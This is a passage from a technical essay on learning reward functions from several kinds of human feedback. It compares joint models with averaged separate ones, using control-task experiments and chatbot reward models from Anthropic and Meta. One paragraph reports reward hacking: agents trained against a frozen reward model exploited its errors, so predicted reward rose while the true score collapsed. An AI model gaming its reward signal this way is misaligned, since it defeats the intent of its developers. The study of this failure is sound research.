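If the robot always starts in the hall, comparisons of fragments can separate the two rewards in the example, but returns and comparisons of whole episodes cannot. Under the original reward, with β = 1, people prefer a minute of staying in the kitchen to a minute of staying in the hall 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward, both fragments earn 0, so people choose at random.

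Comparisons with mistakes in them are more informative than perfect ones because the error rate reveals how much better one episode is than the other. A person with a known β errs more often when the episodes are close. If they never erred, they would pick the better episode every time, whether it was better by 0.1 or by 10. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having enough data to measure the error rate for every pair.

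The other new item in the table is moving reward between outcomes. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a robot trying to reach the kitchen has an even chance of arriving or falling. One reward function gives 1 for arriving and −1 for falling, and another reverses these values. Both make the attempt worth 0 on average, so a demonstrator would behave identically under either. Once the floor dries and the robot always arrives, the attempt is worth 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

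### Combining sources with different gaps

Skalse and colleagues call one source no more ambiguous than another if it distinguishes every pair of rewards that the other distinguishes. Two sources are incomparable if each distinguishes some pair that the other doesn't. They prove that combining two incomparable sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either source alone. Two rewards remain indistinguishable under the combination only if neither source distinguishes them, so each source removes some of the other's ambiguity.

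Their example combines returns with action values, the expected total reward after taking a given action in a given state. Action values would distinguish the two rewards for the hall and kitchen, since staying in the kitchen is worth 10 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped one. They would not distinguish the two rewards for the slippery floor, because they average over outcomes. Returns from the hall would distinguish the slippery floor rewards but not the hall and kitchen rewards.

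But people rarely report action values, and Skalse and colleagues caution that most sources seem to be ambiguous in similar ways in one fixed environment. For example, unlimited noisy comparisons of fragments can distinguish any two rewards that demonstrations can distinguish. With limited data, adding demonstrations may still help a great deal, but the theorem does not quantify the benefit.

Much of this shared ambiguity is harmless if the robot stays in the same environment, because the equivalent rewards have the same best behaviour. Error-free comparisons are an exception. A robot that knows only that punctual delivery ranks above late delivery, and late delivery above a spilled tray, cannot work out whether to risk a spill to be on time. When the environment changes, rewards that used to be equivalent can lead to different best behaviour, as on the dry floor. Skalse and colleagues show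 that if moving reward between outcomes leaves the feedback unchanged, the learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the effects of actions have changed. This result assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action.

Assuming linear rewards and people who make no mistakes, Larian and colleagues also find that unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward. One remedy is to collect feedback in several environments. Their method first picks environments whose constraints on the reward complement each other, then picks informative feedback that is easy to collect within them. With the same budget, this led to better behaviour in new environments than spreading the feedback evenly. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward's weights most when there were only five pieces of feedback, but comparisons did so when feedback was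 unlimited, because people can compare any two episodes, including ones that no good demonstrator would produce.

### Why averaging is partly arbitrary

The theorem applies to someone who has both sources' data and can discard every reward that either source rules out. Score averaging starts from one reward per source, and the average may be inconsistent with both sources.

Sometimes the accidental choices do no harm. If one model has learned the true reward plus some shaping, and another has learned five times the true reward plus different shaping, their average is three times the true reward plus shaping, which leads to the same behaviour as the true reward. But when the models differ in ways that affect behaviour, their scales determine which one dominates the average.

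The averaging experiments of Metz and colleagues show how such scales can arise. For ratings, they trained the model so that its rewards over a clip of up to 50 steps added up to a mark from 1 to 10. A mark of 10 on a full clip means an average reward of 0.2 per step. For descriptions, which assign a value to a group of similar situations, the model learned rewards for single steps in the environment's own units. For comparisons, they used the Bradley-Terry loss, and their main simulated data contained no mistakes. Once a model ranks every pair correctly, scaling up all its scores reduces this loss further, so the final scale depends on when training stops. Baur and colleagues, whose experiments come in the next section, attribute the poor results of averaging partly to such differences in scale and shaping.

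### More consistent raters look more opinionated

Differences in consistency can distort an average even when every model fits its data perfectly. Suppose the features of a reply are now accuracy and clarity, with true weights (1, 2), so clarity matters twice as much. Experts, with a consistency of 4, compare replies that differ only in accuracy. Crowdworkers, with a consistency of 1, compare some pairs that differ only in accuracy and others that differ only in clarity.

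When one reply is more accurate by 1, experts choose it 98% of the time and crowdworkers 73% of the time. The experts make fewer mistakes, but they don't care more about accuracy. A developer who fits each model with β = 1 can't distinguish making fewer mistakes from caring more, and gets weights for accuracy and clarity of (4, 0) from the experts and (1, 2) from the crowdworkers. The zero is a default, because the experts' comparisons provide no evidence about clarity. Averaging the weights gives (2.5, 1), which makes accuracy look two and a half times as important as clarity.

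A joint model with a separate consistency parameter for each source avoids this. The data fix three products:

β_experts × w₁ = 4

β_crowd × w₁ = 1

β_crowd × w₂ = 2

Dividing the third equation by the second gives w₂ = 2w₁, the correct ratio. Dividing the first by the second shows that the experts are four times as consistent. The overall scale stays undetermined because there are four unknowns and three equations, but this doesn't affect how the model ranks replies.

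Pooling the data is not enough if the joint model assumes the same β for everyone, because it would then have to fit both the 98% and the 73% with a single weight for accuracy. With equal numbers of accuracy comparisons from the two groups, the fitted weights would be about (1.8, 2). With ten times as many from the experts, the weights would be about (3.2, 2), and the joint model would get the order of the features wrong too.

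### Joint fitting needs overlap or an assumption

Now suppose the crowdworkers had compared only pairs that differ in clarity. The second equation disappears, leaving

β_experts × w₁ = 4

β_crowd × w₂ = 2

If the two groups are equally consistent, accuracy matters twice as much as clarity. If the experts are four times as consistent as the crowdworkers, accuracy matters half as much as clarity. Any positive ratio between the two weights fits the data perfectly, so a joint model can do no better than separate ones. Separate models would be enough if the developer knew that the experts' consistency was 4 and the crowdworkers' was 1. Dividing the experts' weights for accuracy and clarity, (4, 0), by 4 and adding the crowdworkers' weights, (0, 2), gives (1, 2).

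The earlier padded-answer example also relied on such an assumption. Source A's pairs differed in information and length together, and source B's only in information, so the two sources had no overlap from which to estimate their relative consistency. The joint model recovered the weights (3, −1) because it assumed that everyone's β was 1. If A's raters had been half as consistent as B's, the same percentages would have implied weights that sum to 4. The weight for length would then be +1, meaning that people like long answers.

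When many people judge the same items, there is plenty of overlap. Shejole and colleagues estimate the reward of each item and the consistency of each crowdworker together, and allow negative consistencies for people who deliberately pick the worse item. Their algorithm alternates between updating the consistencies and updating the rewards, holding the other fixed each time. After each round it centres the rewards on zero and rescales them to a standard spread, adjusting the consistencies to match. It outperformed the methods they compared it with on real and simulated data, and still performed well when large numbers of workers clicked at random. Their proof that it works assumes that workers and items are paired at random, which guarantees overlap. Even with overlap, reversing the sign of every reward and every consistency changes no prediction, so choosing between the two solutions requires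 assuming that most workers are honest.

Consistency can also vary with the circumstances. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a model from the economics of consumer choice in which consistency is a function to estimate alongside the reward.

Without overlap, a developer can measure consistency separately. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave people a known reward function, asked them to give feedback as if that reward were their own, and found the β that best explained their choices. Seven people gave comparisons and demonstrations for a robot moving on a grid, with slippery controls that made demonstrating difficult. The researchers learned more from demonstrations when they measured β than when they assumed β = 1. Measuring β made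 little difference for comparisons, where people made few mistakes.

This calibration has to carry over from the known reward to the unknown one. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that it carried over well for short-sighted people, but less well for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because the second group's apparent consistency varied with the reward. They leave open how to find β when people cannot easily adopt someone else's goals.

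Ratings can also fix the scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model in which both the reward and the amount of noise vary from reply to reply. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish large rewards with a lot of noise from small rewards with little. Adding two labels per reply, which record whether it clears each of two fixed thresholds, determines both the reward and the noise. For example, if a reply clears a threshold of 0 with probability 84% and a threshold of 1 with probability 50%, its normal distribution must have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Using the same thresholds in two sources would put their rewards on one scale if both groups understood the thresholds the same way.

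### A common likelihood for different kinds of feedback

Overlap is easy to recognise when both sources consist of comparisons. To find overlap between a comparison and a press of a stop button, a modeller needs to express both in terms of the same reward. Reward-rational choice, the framework of Jeon and colleagues, makes this possible. It gives each kind of feedback a set of options and a grounding function, which translates every option into robot behaviour that the reward function can score. A stop, for instance, becomes a comparison between the robot's route so far, followed by staying put, and its full planned route.

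Jeon and colleagues assume that a person's choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average. They derive the exponential form of their choice probabilities as the one that assumes the least beyond this. Their joint likelihood has a separate β for each kind of feedback.

Suppose people watch two clips, one of a robot stopping at the edge of a rug and one of it driving across, and 73% prefer the first. When supervisors see the robot about to cross the rug, they press stop 95% of the time. The options are the same in both cases, so the difference in reward is the same, and β must be about three times as high for stops as for comparisons. Supervisors also stop the robot before a puddle 88% of the time, and nobody has compared clips of puddles. Separate models with β = 1 would give the rug a penalty of 1, based on the comparisons, and the puddle a penalty of 2, based on the stops. The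 joint model divides the 2 by three, which makes the puddle about two-thirds as bad as the rug.

The conversion is only as accurate as the grounding. Praise and punishment, for example, may not be direct reports of reward. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people praise a robot for doing better than they expected, so a supervisor with low expectations may praise mediocre behaviour. A joint model that treated this praise as a direct report of reward would carry the error into its inferences from every other source, as a later section discusses.

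The joint likelihood also leaves out the person's choice of which kind of feedback to give. Someone who turns a robot off could have corrected it instead, so that choice is evidence about the reward. Jeon and colleagues suggest modelling it as another reward-rational choice. Separately fitted models would have no way to use this evidence.

### Standardising scores before averaging

A common and much simpler way to handle unequal scales is to standardise each model's scores. The developer subtracts the model's mean score over some set of replies and divides by the standard deviation, so that every model has the same spread.

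Standardising helps only a little with the experts and crowdworkers. If accuracy and clarity vary independently across a set of replies, each with a standard deviation of 1, standardising turns the experts' weights from (4, 0) into (1, 0) and the crowdworkers' from (1, 2) into (0.45, 0.89). The average is (0.72, 0.45), so accuracy still looks 1.6 times as important as clarity. Dividing each model by its true consistency would still leave an error, because the average of (1, 0) and (1, 2) is (1, 1), which weights accuracy and clarity equally. That error comes from the experts' default weight of zero for clarity, which no rescaling can correct.

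When the sources don't overlap at all, standardising replaces an unknown ratio with an arbitrary one. The weights (4, 0) and (0, 2) become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which makes accuracy and clarity look equally important. If clarity varied twice as much in the chosen replies, the weights would become (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and accuracy would look twice as important. The ratio depends on the replies used to standardise, which contain no new evidence about what people want.

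Standardising can discard useful information. Suppose both groups had made the same number of comparisons, between replies that varied in every feature but differed only slightly in reward. Once both groups' answers were on the same scale, the experts' answers should get 16 times the weight of the crowdworkers'. The raw average gives them 4 times the weight, because the experts' scores are more spread out, and its mean squared error is 36% above the minimum. The standardised average weights the groups equally, and its error is about 4.5 times the minimum.

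Standardising is easier to justify when the spread of a rater's marks reflects habit. *PEBS* (2026) describes raters who stretch, compress or shift a 0–100 scale, and argues that naively pooling their marks confuses these habits with differences in reward. Putting all raters on a common scale removes the effect of these habits, as long as the raters saw similar replies. If one rater saw only good replies, standardising would make about half of them look worse than average.

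Which numbers the developer standardises also matters. The standard deviation of the four rewards in the hall and kitchen example is 0.43 before shaping and 6.7 after. Standardising rewards step by step would therefore give one of two equivalent models over 15 times the weight of the other. Standardising the totals of whole episodes from the same start avoids this, because shaping shifts all of those totals equally. For chatbots, the developer can similarly measure the spread of rewards among replies to the same prompt, which removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt.

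A more reliable way to match scales is to have both groups judge a few of the same pairs. The experts' 98% and the crowdworkers' 73% on the same accuracy comparison show that the experts' scores must be divided by four. To recover the correct weights (1, 2), the developer must also know that the experts' data contain no information about clarity. The developer can learn this by fitting a joint model or by obtaining the experts' information matrix along with their weights.

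## Experiments with several kinds of feedback in control tasks

Researchers often test reward learning on control tasks, such as video games and simulated robots, because these tasks have a known true reward. This lets them hide the reward from the learner, simulate feedback based on it, and measure how much of it a trained agent collects. Most of the studies here test whether several kinds of feedback work better than one. Only Baur and colleagues directly compare a joint model with an average of separate ones.

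### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined two kinds of feedback in nine video games. They first trained the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to imitate an expert player's demonstrations. An annotator then compared pairs of clips of the agent's play, each under two seconds long, and the researchers fitted one reward model to these comparisons. They used reinforcement learning to improve the policy against this reward model while collecting more comparisons.

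This basic version was staged, since the demonstrations trained the policy and only the comparisons trained the reward model. A second version was partly joint, because both kinds of feedback trained a single reward function. The researchers paired clips of the expert with clips of the early agent and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better.

The automatic labels helped in some games and hurt in others. In Private Eye, which takes a lot of exploration, adding comparisons made the agent much worse than plain imitation unless the demonstrations were also used to train the reward model. In Breakout the labels hurt because they marked the expert's play as better even though the expert had missed a strong strategy, tunnelling behind the wall.

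In most runs, a program that read the game's score supplied the comparisons. When human contractors supplied them, results were similar in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalized the agent for dying, which does not lower the game's score.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, also started with demonstrations, but inferred the reward from both demonstrations and comparisons. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They used the demonstrations to update a prior over the weights, then updated the resulting posterior with each answer to a comparison.

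Feedback was collected in stages here, but inference was still joint, because the posterior is the same whatever order the likelihoods are multiplied in. The order of collection matters only because the robot chooses its own questions, and after a demonstration it can ask about whatever the demonstration left unclear. In simulations, starting with the demonstration had a small but consistent advantage.

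Adding one demonstration greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed. A demonstration and 10 comparisons gave as accurate an estimate as 30 comparisons alone in a driving simulator, 35 in a lunar landing game and 20 with a simulated robot arm. But on the robot arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations, which concentrated the posterior in the wrong place. Their likelihood for demonstrations may also have contributed, because it leaves out the usual denominator, which compares a demonstration with everything else the person could have done. Without that denominator, each extra demonstration pushes the weights further towards whatever features it contains.

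They also had 15 people train a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. People preferred the robot trained on both kinds of feedback. The robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't reach for its goal, because its learned reward put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle.

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) trained a neural network on demonstrations, comparisons and corrections, without using known features. In a correction, a person pushes the robot's arm onto a better path. Their program makes slightly distorted copies of each demonstrated or corrected path, and the network learns to score the original higher. The training loss is the sum of the losses for the three kinds of feedback. The number of distorted copies affects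 how much each kind counts, so the designer still sets their relative weights by hand.

Simulated users taught a robot arm better with two inputs of each of three kinds than with six of one kind or three each of two kinds. Fifteen people then taught an arm using this joint method and three others, giving six inputs each time. The other methods learned only from demonstrations, or from demonstrations and comparisons. The joint method came closest to the intended behaviour in all three tasks, although its advantage over simple imitation was statistically significant in only one. The study supports combining kinds of feedback, but it does not show which way of combining them is best, because none of the other methods averaged separate reward models.

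### Averaging six reward models

Metz and colleagues tested averaging with more kinds of feedback, six in total: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (values for groups of similar situations) and comparisons between descriptions. They used ten simulated tasks, of which six involve a body learning to move (such as HalfCheetah and Walker2d), one involves a robot arm and three involve cars.

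To simulate the feedback, the researchers trained expert agents and saved copies at 20 points during training, so that the clips ranged from clumsy to skilled play. The true reward determined the ratings, comparisons and descriptions, while the best experts supplied the demonstrations and corrections. Each task had about 10,000 items of each type of feedback. They fitted one reward model per type and trained new agents against each model.

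The best type of feedback varied by task. The two types based on descriptions generally did best, but demonstrations did better on Swimmer, and other types often matched or beat comparisons. A reward model's accuracy also did not reliably predict how well an agent trained with it would perform. On Ant, several reward models correlated closely with the true reward but produced mediocre agents. On Humanoid, some with low correlations produced agents nearly as good as the experts.

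Metz and colleagues standardised each model's rewards using a running mean and standard deviation before averaging them. The plain average gave all six models equal weight. For the weighted version, they estimated each model's uncertainty from the disagreement among four overlapping networks trained on the same type of feedback.

On HalfCheetah, averaging matched the best single feedback type and clearly beat the mean result of the six types. On Walker2d, it did no better than that mean and sometimes did worse, so picking one type at random would have worked about as well. Metz and colleagues suggest that poorly calibrated uncertainty estimates may have limited the performance of the weighted version.

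Preliminary experiments on HalfCheetah tested averages of smaller sets of models. Every pair without corrections, the weakest type of feedback, trained a better agent than either of its two models did alone. Averages that included corrections tended to do worse. Averaging can therefore improve on every model in the set, but one weak model can cancel the benefit.

All six types of feedback covered roughly the same behaviour, which favoured averaging because no model had a blind spot like source A's in the chatbot example. The standardisation was less favourable to averaging. It was applied to the rewards for single steps, so it did not remove the effects of shaping. Metz and colleagues did not fit a joint model, so their results do not show whether one would have done better on Walker2d.

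### One reward function for four kinds of feedback

Baur and colleagues fit a joint model to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. Its single reward network, the reward encoder, outputs a normal distribution over the reward for any situation and action. A second network estimates action values, which are needed to compute the likelihoods for demonstrations and stops.

Training maximises a single objective:

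sum over types of the average log likelihood − λ₁ × distance from the prior + λ₂ × agreement between rewards and action values

The first term trains the encoder to make the observed feedback probable. The second, a KL divergence, keeps the estimated rewards close to a standard normal prior. The third requires the reward for a step to be close to the value of the action taken minus the discounted value of the next action. In the earlier example of the hall and kitchen, staying in the kitchen has a value of 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the reward for a step there should be 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1.

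This is a form of variational inference, which replaces a posterior that is too hard to compute with the closest distribution from a simpler family. The simpler family here treats the rewards for different steps as independent, and so omits their correlations. Reproducing a joint fit from separate models would require those correlations. The joint method can omit them because the encoder learns from all the feedback before it is summarised.

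Baur and colleagues tune λ₁ and λ₂ but set no explicit weights for the different types of feedback. Their published formula still weights the types implicitly, because it averages the log likelihood within each type, whereas Bayes' rule would sum the log likelihoods of all the items. With averaging, a single demonstration gets the same weight in the objective as a set of 64 comparisons.

The researchers tested the method in three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks. Each grid world had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land safely, had 256 comparisons, 256 ratings, 256 stops and 32 demonstrations. A program simulated all the feedback. The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards and scored them by the true reward. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches a nearly optimal agent trained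 on the true reward.

They compared the joint model with averaging on four of the tasks. The table also gives their results for each type alone.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Average of separate models | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid_sparse | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| grid_cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| grid_trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 47.3 | 95.3 |
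| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 59.9 | 93.5 |

The joint model beat averaging on all four tasks. The difference on grid_sparse is too small to mean much, since one complete failure in ten runs would lower a score by 10 points. On the other three tasks, the difference was between 34 and 48 points, and averaging also scored below the mean of the four single-type results (66 on grid_cliff, 58 on grid_trap and 72 on LunarLander).

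Averaging can do worse than a typical single model. For example, suppose a robot can pass a trap on the left, pass it on the right, or walk straight into it. One model scores these routes at 3, 0 and 2, and another scores them at 0, 3 and 2. An agent trained on either model avoids the trap. The average scores are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so an agent trained on the average walks into it.

On LunarLander, demonstrations alone scored 115.7 and the joint model scored 93.5. Scores can exceed 100 because the reference agent is only approximately optimal. Someone who knew that the demonstrations were good would have done better here to ignore the other feedback. On Acrobot, a double-pendulum task, demonstrations alone scored 99.7 and the joint model 97.9. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the joint model scored 100.

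In the grid worlds, Baur and colleagues also compared the joint method with MCMC. The joint method did as well or better in about a thirtieth of the time, so the variational approximation did not noticeably worsen the agents' performance.

Agents could behave well without an accurate reward. Baur and colleagues measured accuracy with the EPIC distance, which ignores shaping and changes of scale. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. The joint model's distances were 0.38 on grid_sparse, 0.48 on grid_cliff and 0.52 on grid_trap. These were the lowest or nearly the lowest of any combination of feedback, but still far from 0. The agents nevertheless scored between 95 and 100.

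The remaining errors could matter if the environment changes. The researchers tested this by keeping the learned rewards fixed and retraining agents in altered versions of the tasks, for example with more random movement in the grids or stronger wind in LunarLander. In the grids and Acrobot, performance generally fell more slowly with rewards learned from all four types of feedback than with rewards learned from one. On LunarLander, demonstrations alone remained competitive. These tests did not include averaged models.

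### Equal amounts of feedback

In the main experiments, a model trained on four types of feedback had more data than one trained on a single type. In the grid worlds, for example, the joint model had 385 items, while a model trained on comparisons alone had 64. Baur and colleagues therefore ran another set of experiments limited to 64 items per task, or 256 for LunarLander. For each combination of types, an automated search chose the training parameters and how to divide the items among the types.

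| Task | Best single type | Best pair | All four types | All four, original amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid_sparse | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations, ratings) | 52.9 | 100.0 |
| grid_cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations, ratings) | 61.9 | 100.0 |
| grid_trap | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons, ratings) | 46.3 | 95.3 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 (demonstrations, ratings) | 112.4 | 93.5 |

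With the same total amount of feedback, using all four types no longer had a clear advantage in the grid worlds. On grid_trap it was much worse than using comparisons alone. The scores on grid_sparse and grid_cliff are noisier, with standard errors of up to about 12 points, but they show no advantage for all four types either. Much of the original advantage over single types in the grids therefore seems to come from having more feedback.

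Some pairs of feedback types still did much better than either type alone. On grid_cliff, demonstrations scored 45.4 and ratings 61.6, but a mixture of the two scored 99.1 with no more items in total. The two types can complement each other because a demonstration shows a good route, while ratings can also cover behaviour off that route.

On LunarLander, the joint model scored 112.4 with 256 items, but 93.5 in the original experiment, which used 800. Extra feedback should not normally make a model worse, so the division of the items and the training settings probably matter a great deal. On Acrobot and CartPole, nearly every combination scored between 97 and 100, so these results show little about which combinations are better.

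The equal-budget experiments measured how much different mixtures of feedback help a joint method. They did not include averaging, so we can't tell from them whether averaging would do better or worse with less data.

### False assumptions about noise

Baur and colleagues also tested the joint model when its assumptions about the reliability of the feedback were wrong. In one test, the simulated comparisons had a consistency parameter of 0.01, while the model assumed 5. At 5, people choose the better of two clips 99% of the time when it is better by 1, but at 0.01 they choose almost at random. For demonstrations, the true consistency was 0.1 and the assumed value was 10. The researchers also added noise to the ratings that the model did not allow for, and made the simulated supervisor much slower to press stop than the model assumed.

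The table shows the joint model's scores in the grid worlds when it used all four types of feedback.

| Feedback with false settings | grid_cliff | grid_sparse | grid_trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Comparisons | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Demonstrations | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| All four | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |

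The joint model kept at least 90% of its performance when the false settings affected comparisons, ratings or stops. Models trained on one of these types alone usually lost far more. With false settings, the model trained on comparisons alone scored 46.9 on grid_cliff and 20.0 on grid_sparse.

Bad demonstrations were much more damaging, cutting performance to 38% of its original level on grid_cliff, 50% on grid_sparse and 77% on grid_trap. One likely reason is that there was only one demonstration, so its errors could not cancel out as they tend to across 64 random comparisons. The model was also built on the assumption that the demonstrator almost always chose the best action, so each aimless step counted as strong evidence.

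Comparisons and ratings without the demonstration did better, scoring 91.9 on grid_cliff, 82.3 on grid_sparse and 90.0 on grid_trap. An averaged model might have limited the damage, because the bad demonstration would have affected only one of its four components, but Baur and colleagues did not test this.

### What the comparison isolates

This joint method worked much better than this way of averaging on three tasks. The results do not show how much of the gap came from fitting the data together, because the two approaches also differed in other ways.

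The joint model used variational inference, with a prior and a penalty that tied rewards to action values. Baur and colleagues describe the averaging baseline as non-variational, so its component models may have been worse than the single-type models in the table. The joint model's regularisation could have improved its results even without pooling.

The averaging rule was also simple, and Baur and colleagues do not report whether they standardised the scores first. If they did not, one model could have dominated the average only because its scores had a larger scale. Metz and colleagues did standardise, and averaging still failed on Walker2d, but their standardisation did not remove differences in shaping.

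Simulated feedback also suits a joint model, because in the main experiments the program generated feedback using almost the same formulas that the joint model assumed, and the model had the right noise settings. Real people may have habits that none of the formulas describe. The tests with false settings cover only errors in the amount of noise or in the supervisor's willingness to press stop, not systematic errors such as a rater always favouring faster movement.

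Ibarz and colleagues found another reason to be cautious about judging a reward model by the score of an agent trained on it. When they froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it, the agent learned to exploit the model's errors in three of the nine games. Its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed. A small error in one part of the reward function can therefore greatly lower the final score, so a gap of 40 points does not necessarily mean that one reward function is much less accurate overall.

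A controlled experiment could average the mean rewards of Baur and colleagues' four single-type models. These models use the same encoder, likelihoods and penalties as the joint model, so the comparison would not be affected by differences in training method. Each model's prior penalty should be a quarter as strong, since otherwise the average would contain too much of the prior, as in the earlier example of raters comparing short and long replies.

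The experimenters could then improve the averaging rule. First, they could match the models' scales using total rewards for whole episodes from the same start, which removes the effects of shaping. Next, they could choose the weights using a small set of new comparisons, and also train the joint model on those comparisons. If the joint model still did better, that would be good evidence that fitting the data together keeps information that a weighted average loses.

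The reverse test, with ordinary neural networks in place of the variational ones, would also help. One network would learn from all four types of feedback, and four others would learn from one type each. If pooling is the main cause of the gap, the gap should appear here too. Repeating both tests, first with sources that cover the same situations and then with sources that cover different ones, would show how much the gap depends on blind spots.

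Researchers could compare the two approaches with real people by extending Mehta and Losey's study, in which each participant gave the joint method two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. They could use the same six inputs to fit a separate model for each type of feedback, average the three models, and ask the participant to compare the resulting behaviour with the joint model's. The corrections and comparisons would still be responses to a robot trained by the joint method, so a fair test would also need participants who teach a robot that uses the average from the start.

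## Separate and joint reward models for language models

Chatbot developers also have to choose between joint and separate reward models when they use feedback from real people. In 2022 Anthropic trained one reward model on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas Meta trained two for Llama 2 a year later.

### One model at Anthropic

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to a language model and choose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with everyday tasks and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the worse one in training.

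A reward model trained on only one of these sources did much worse than chance on the other. This is possible because the sources can rank the same two answers in opposite order. If someone asks how to rob a bank, the more useful answer is usually also the more harmful one.

Bai and colleagues then varied the share of harmlessness data from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on a mixture learned to judge both kinds of conversation, and the exact mixture mattered less for larger models. They also tried giving harmlessness comparisons up to ten times the weight of helpfulness comparisons. Compared with equal weighting, tenfold weighting lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

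Mixing made calibration slightly worse, since the mixed model was slightly underconfident while a model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated. Adding a third source, comparisons of summaries, did not reduce the accuracy of large models on any of the data.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the mixed model may first identify the type of request and then score the replies to suit it. An average of two single-source models cannot do this. Suppose the helpfulness model always scores an answer 2 points above a refusal, and the harmlessness model always scores the refusal 2 points above the answer. An average with fixed weights will score the same kind of reply higher for every request, so it will either favor helping with bank robberies or favor refusing to help with homework. Each dataset covers mainly one type of request, so a model must be trained on both to learn that the right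 reply depends on the request.

Real single-source models can be nearly this extreme. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained small models on Anthropic's data. On a test of borderline requests, the models trained only on harmlessness preferred a refusal 99% of the time when refusing was right, but preferred the answer only 6% of the time when answering was right.

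### Two models at Meta

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained two reward models because its researchers expected this to make the task easier. A single model would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as pick the better reply. Bai and colleagues thought their mixed model had learned to make that distinction.

The models were not fully separate, however. After trying many mixtures, the researchers trained the helpfulness model on all their helpfulness comparisons, along with safety comparisons and public datasets. About 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. Including this data was especially useful for comparing replies when both were safe, as they were in 47% of Meta's safety comparisons.

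| Test comparisons | Accuracy of helpfulness model | Accuracy of safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta, safety | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 71.0% | 74.7% |

Each model did best on its own subject, but the helpfulness model was less than 2 points behind the safety model on Meta's safety comparisons. The helpfulness model was in effect a fairly good mixed model. Meta's accuracy tables have no results for a joint model trained on all the data, so we can't tell from them how much the second model added.

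During reinforcement learning, Meta switched between the two scores instead of averaging them. A reply received its safety score if that score was below 0.15 or if the prompt was tagged as likely to provoke unsafe replies. Otherwise it received its helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe replies.

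Switching avoids the problem with fixed weights, but it can rank an unsafe reply above a safe one. Suppose a prompt has no tag, and one reply is unsafe, with a safety score of 0.14, while another is safe but useless, with a helpfulness score of 0.05. The unsafe reply gets the higher reward because the rule compares its safety score with the other reply's helpfulness score as if they were on the same scale.

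### Mixed and single-source models compared

Tanwar and Atanasova made the comparison missing from Meta's tables by training each of six small language models from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both, with three random seeds. They conclude that the models trained on both often did worse than the specialised ones.

The size of the loss depended on the task. Averaged over 17 tests of helpfulness, the mixed models scored 50.3% and the helpfulness models 51.3%. But on one test of refusing dangerous requests, the harmlessness models scored 96%, while the published figures imply that the mixed models scored at most about 45%.

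The balance of the data may explain part of this. By Meta's count, Anthropic's data contain about 122,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. A mixture in those proportions favours helpfulness, and Bai and colleagues had found that small models were sensitive to the mixture.

Tanwar and Atanasova also found that when at least one specialised model was right, the mixed model was right 57% of the time on helpfulness tests and 62% of the time on harmlessness tests. This is a very demanding standard, because someone combining two models does not know which one to believe. If two models disagreed about every pair, one of them would always be right, even if both were guessing.

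The researchers found better evidence of interference when they examined the networks. Nearly half of the neurons most active for helpfulness were also among the most active for harmlessness. When they copied these neurons' activity from the two specialised models into the mixed model, its choices moved in opposite directions.

### What a network can share

When the features of a reply are known in advance, as information and length were in the running example, joint training helps by pooling evidence about their weights. A neural reward model also has to learn the features. It turns a prompt and reply into a long list of numbers, and a final layer, called the head, computes a score as their weighted sum.

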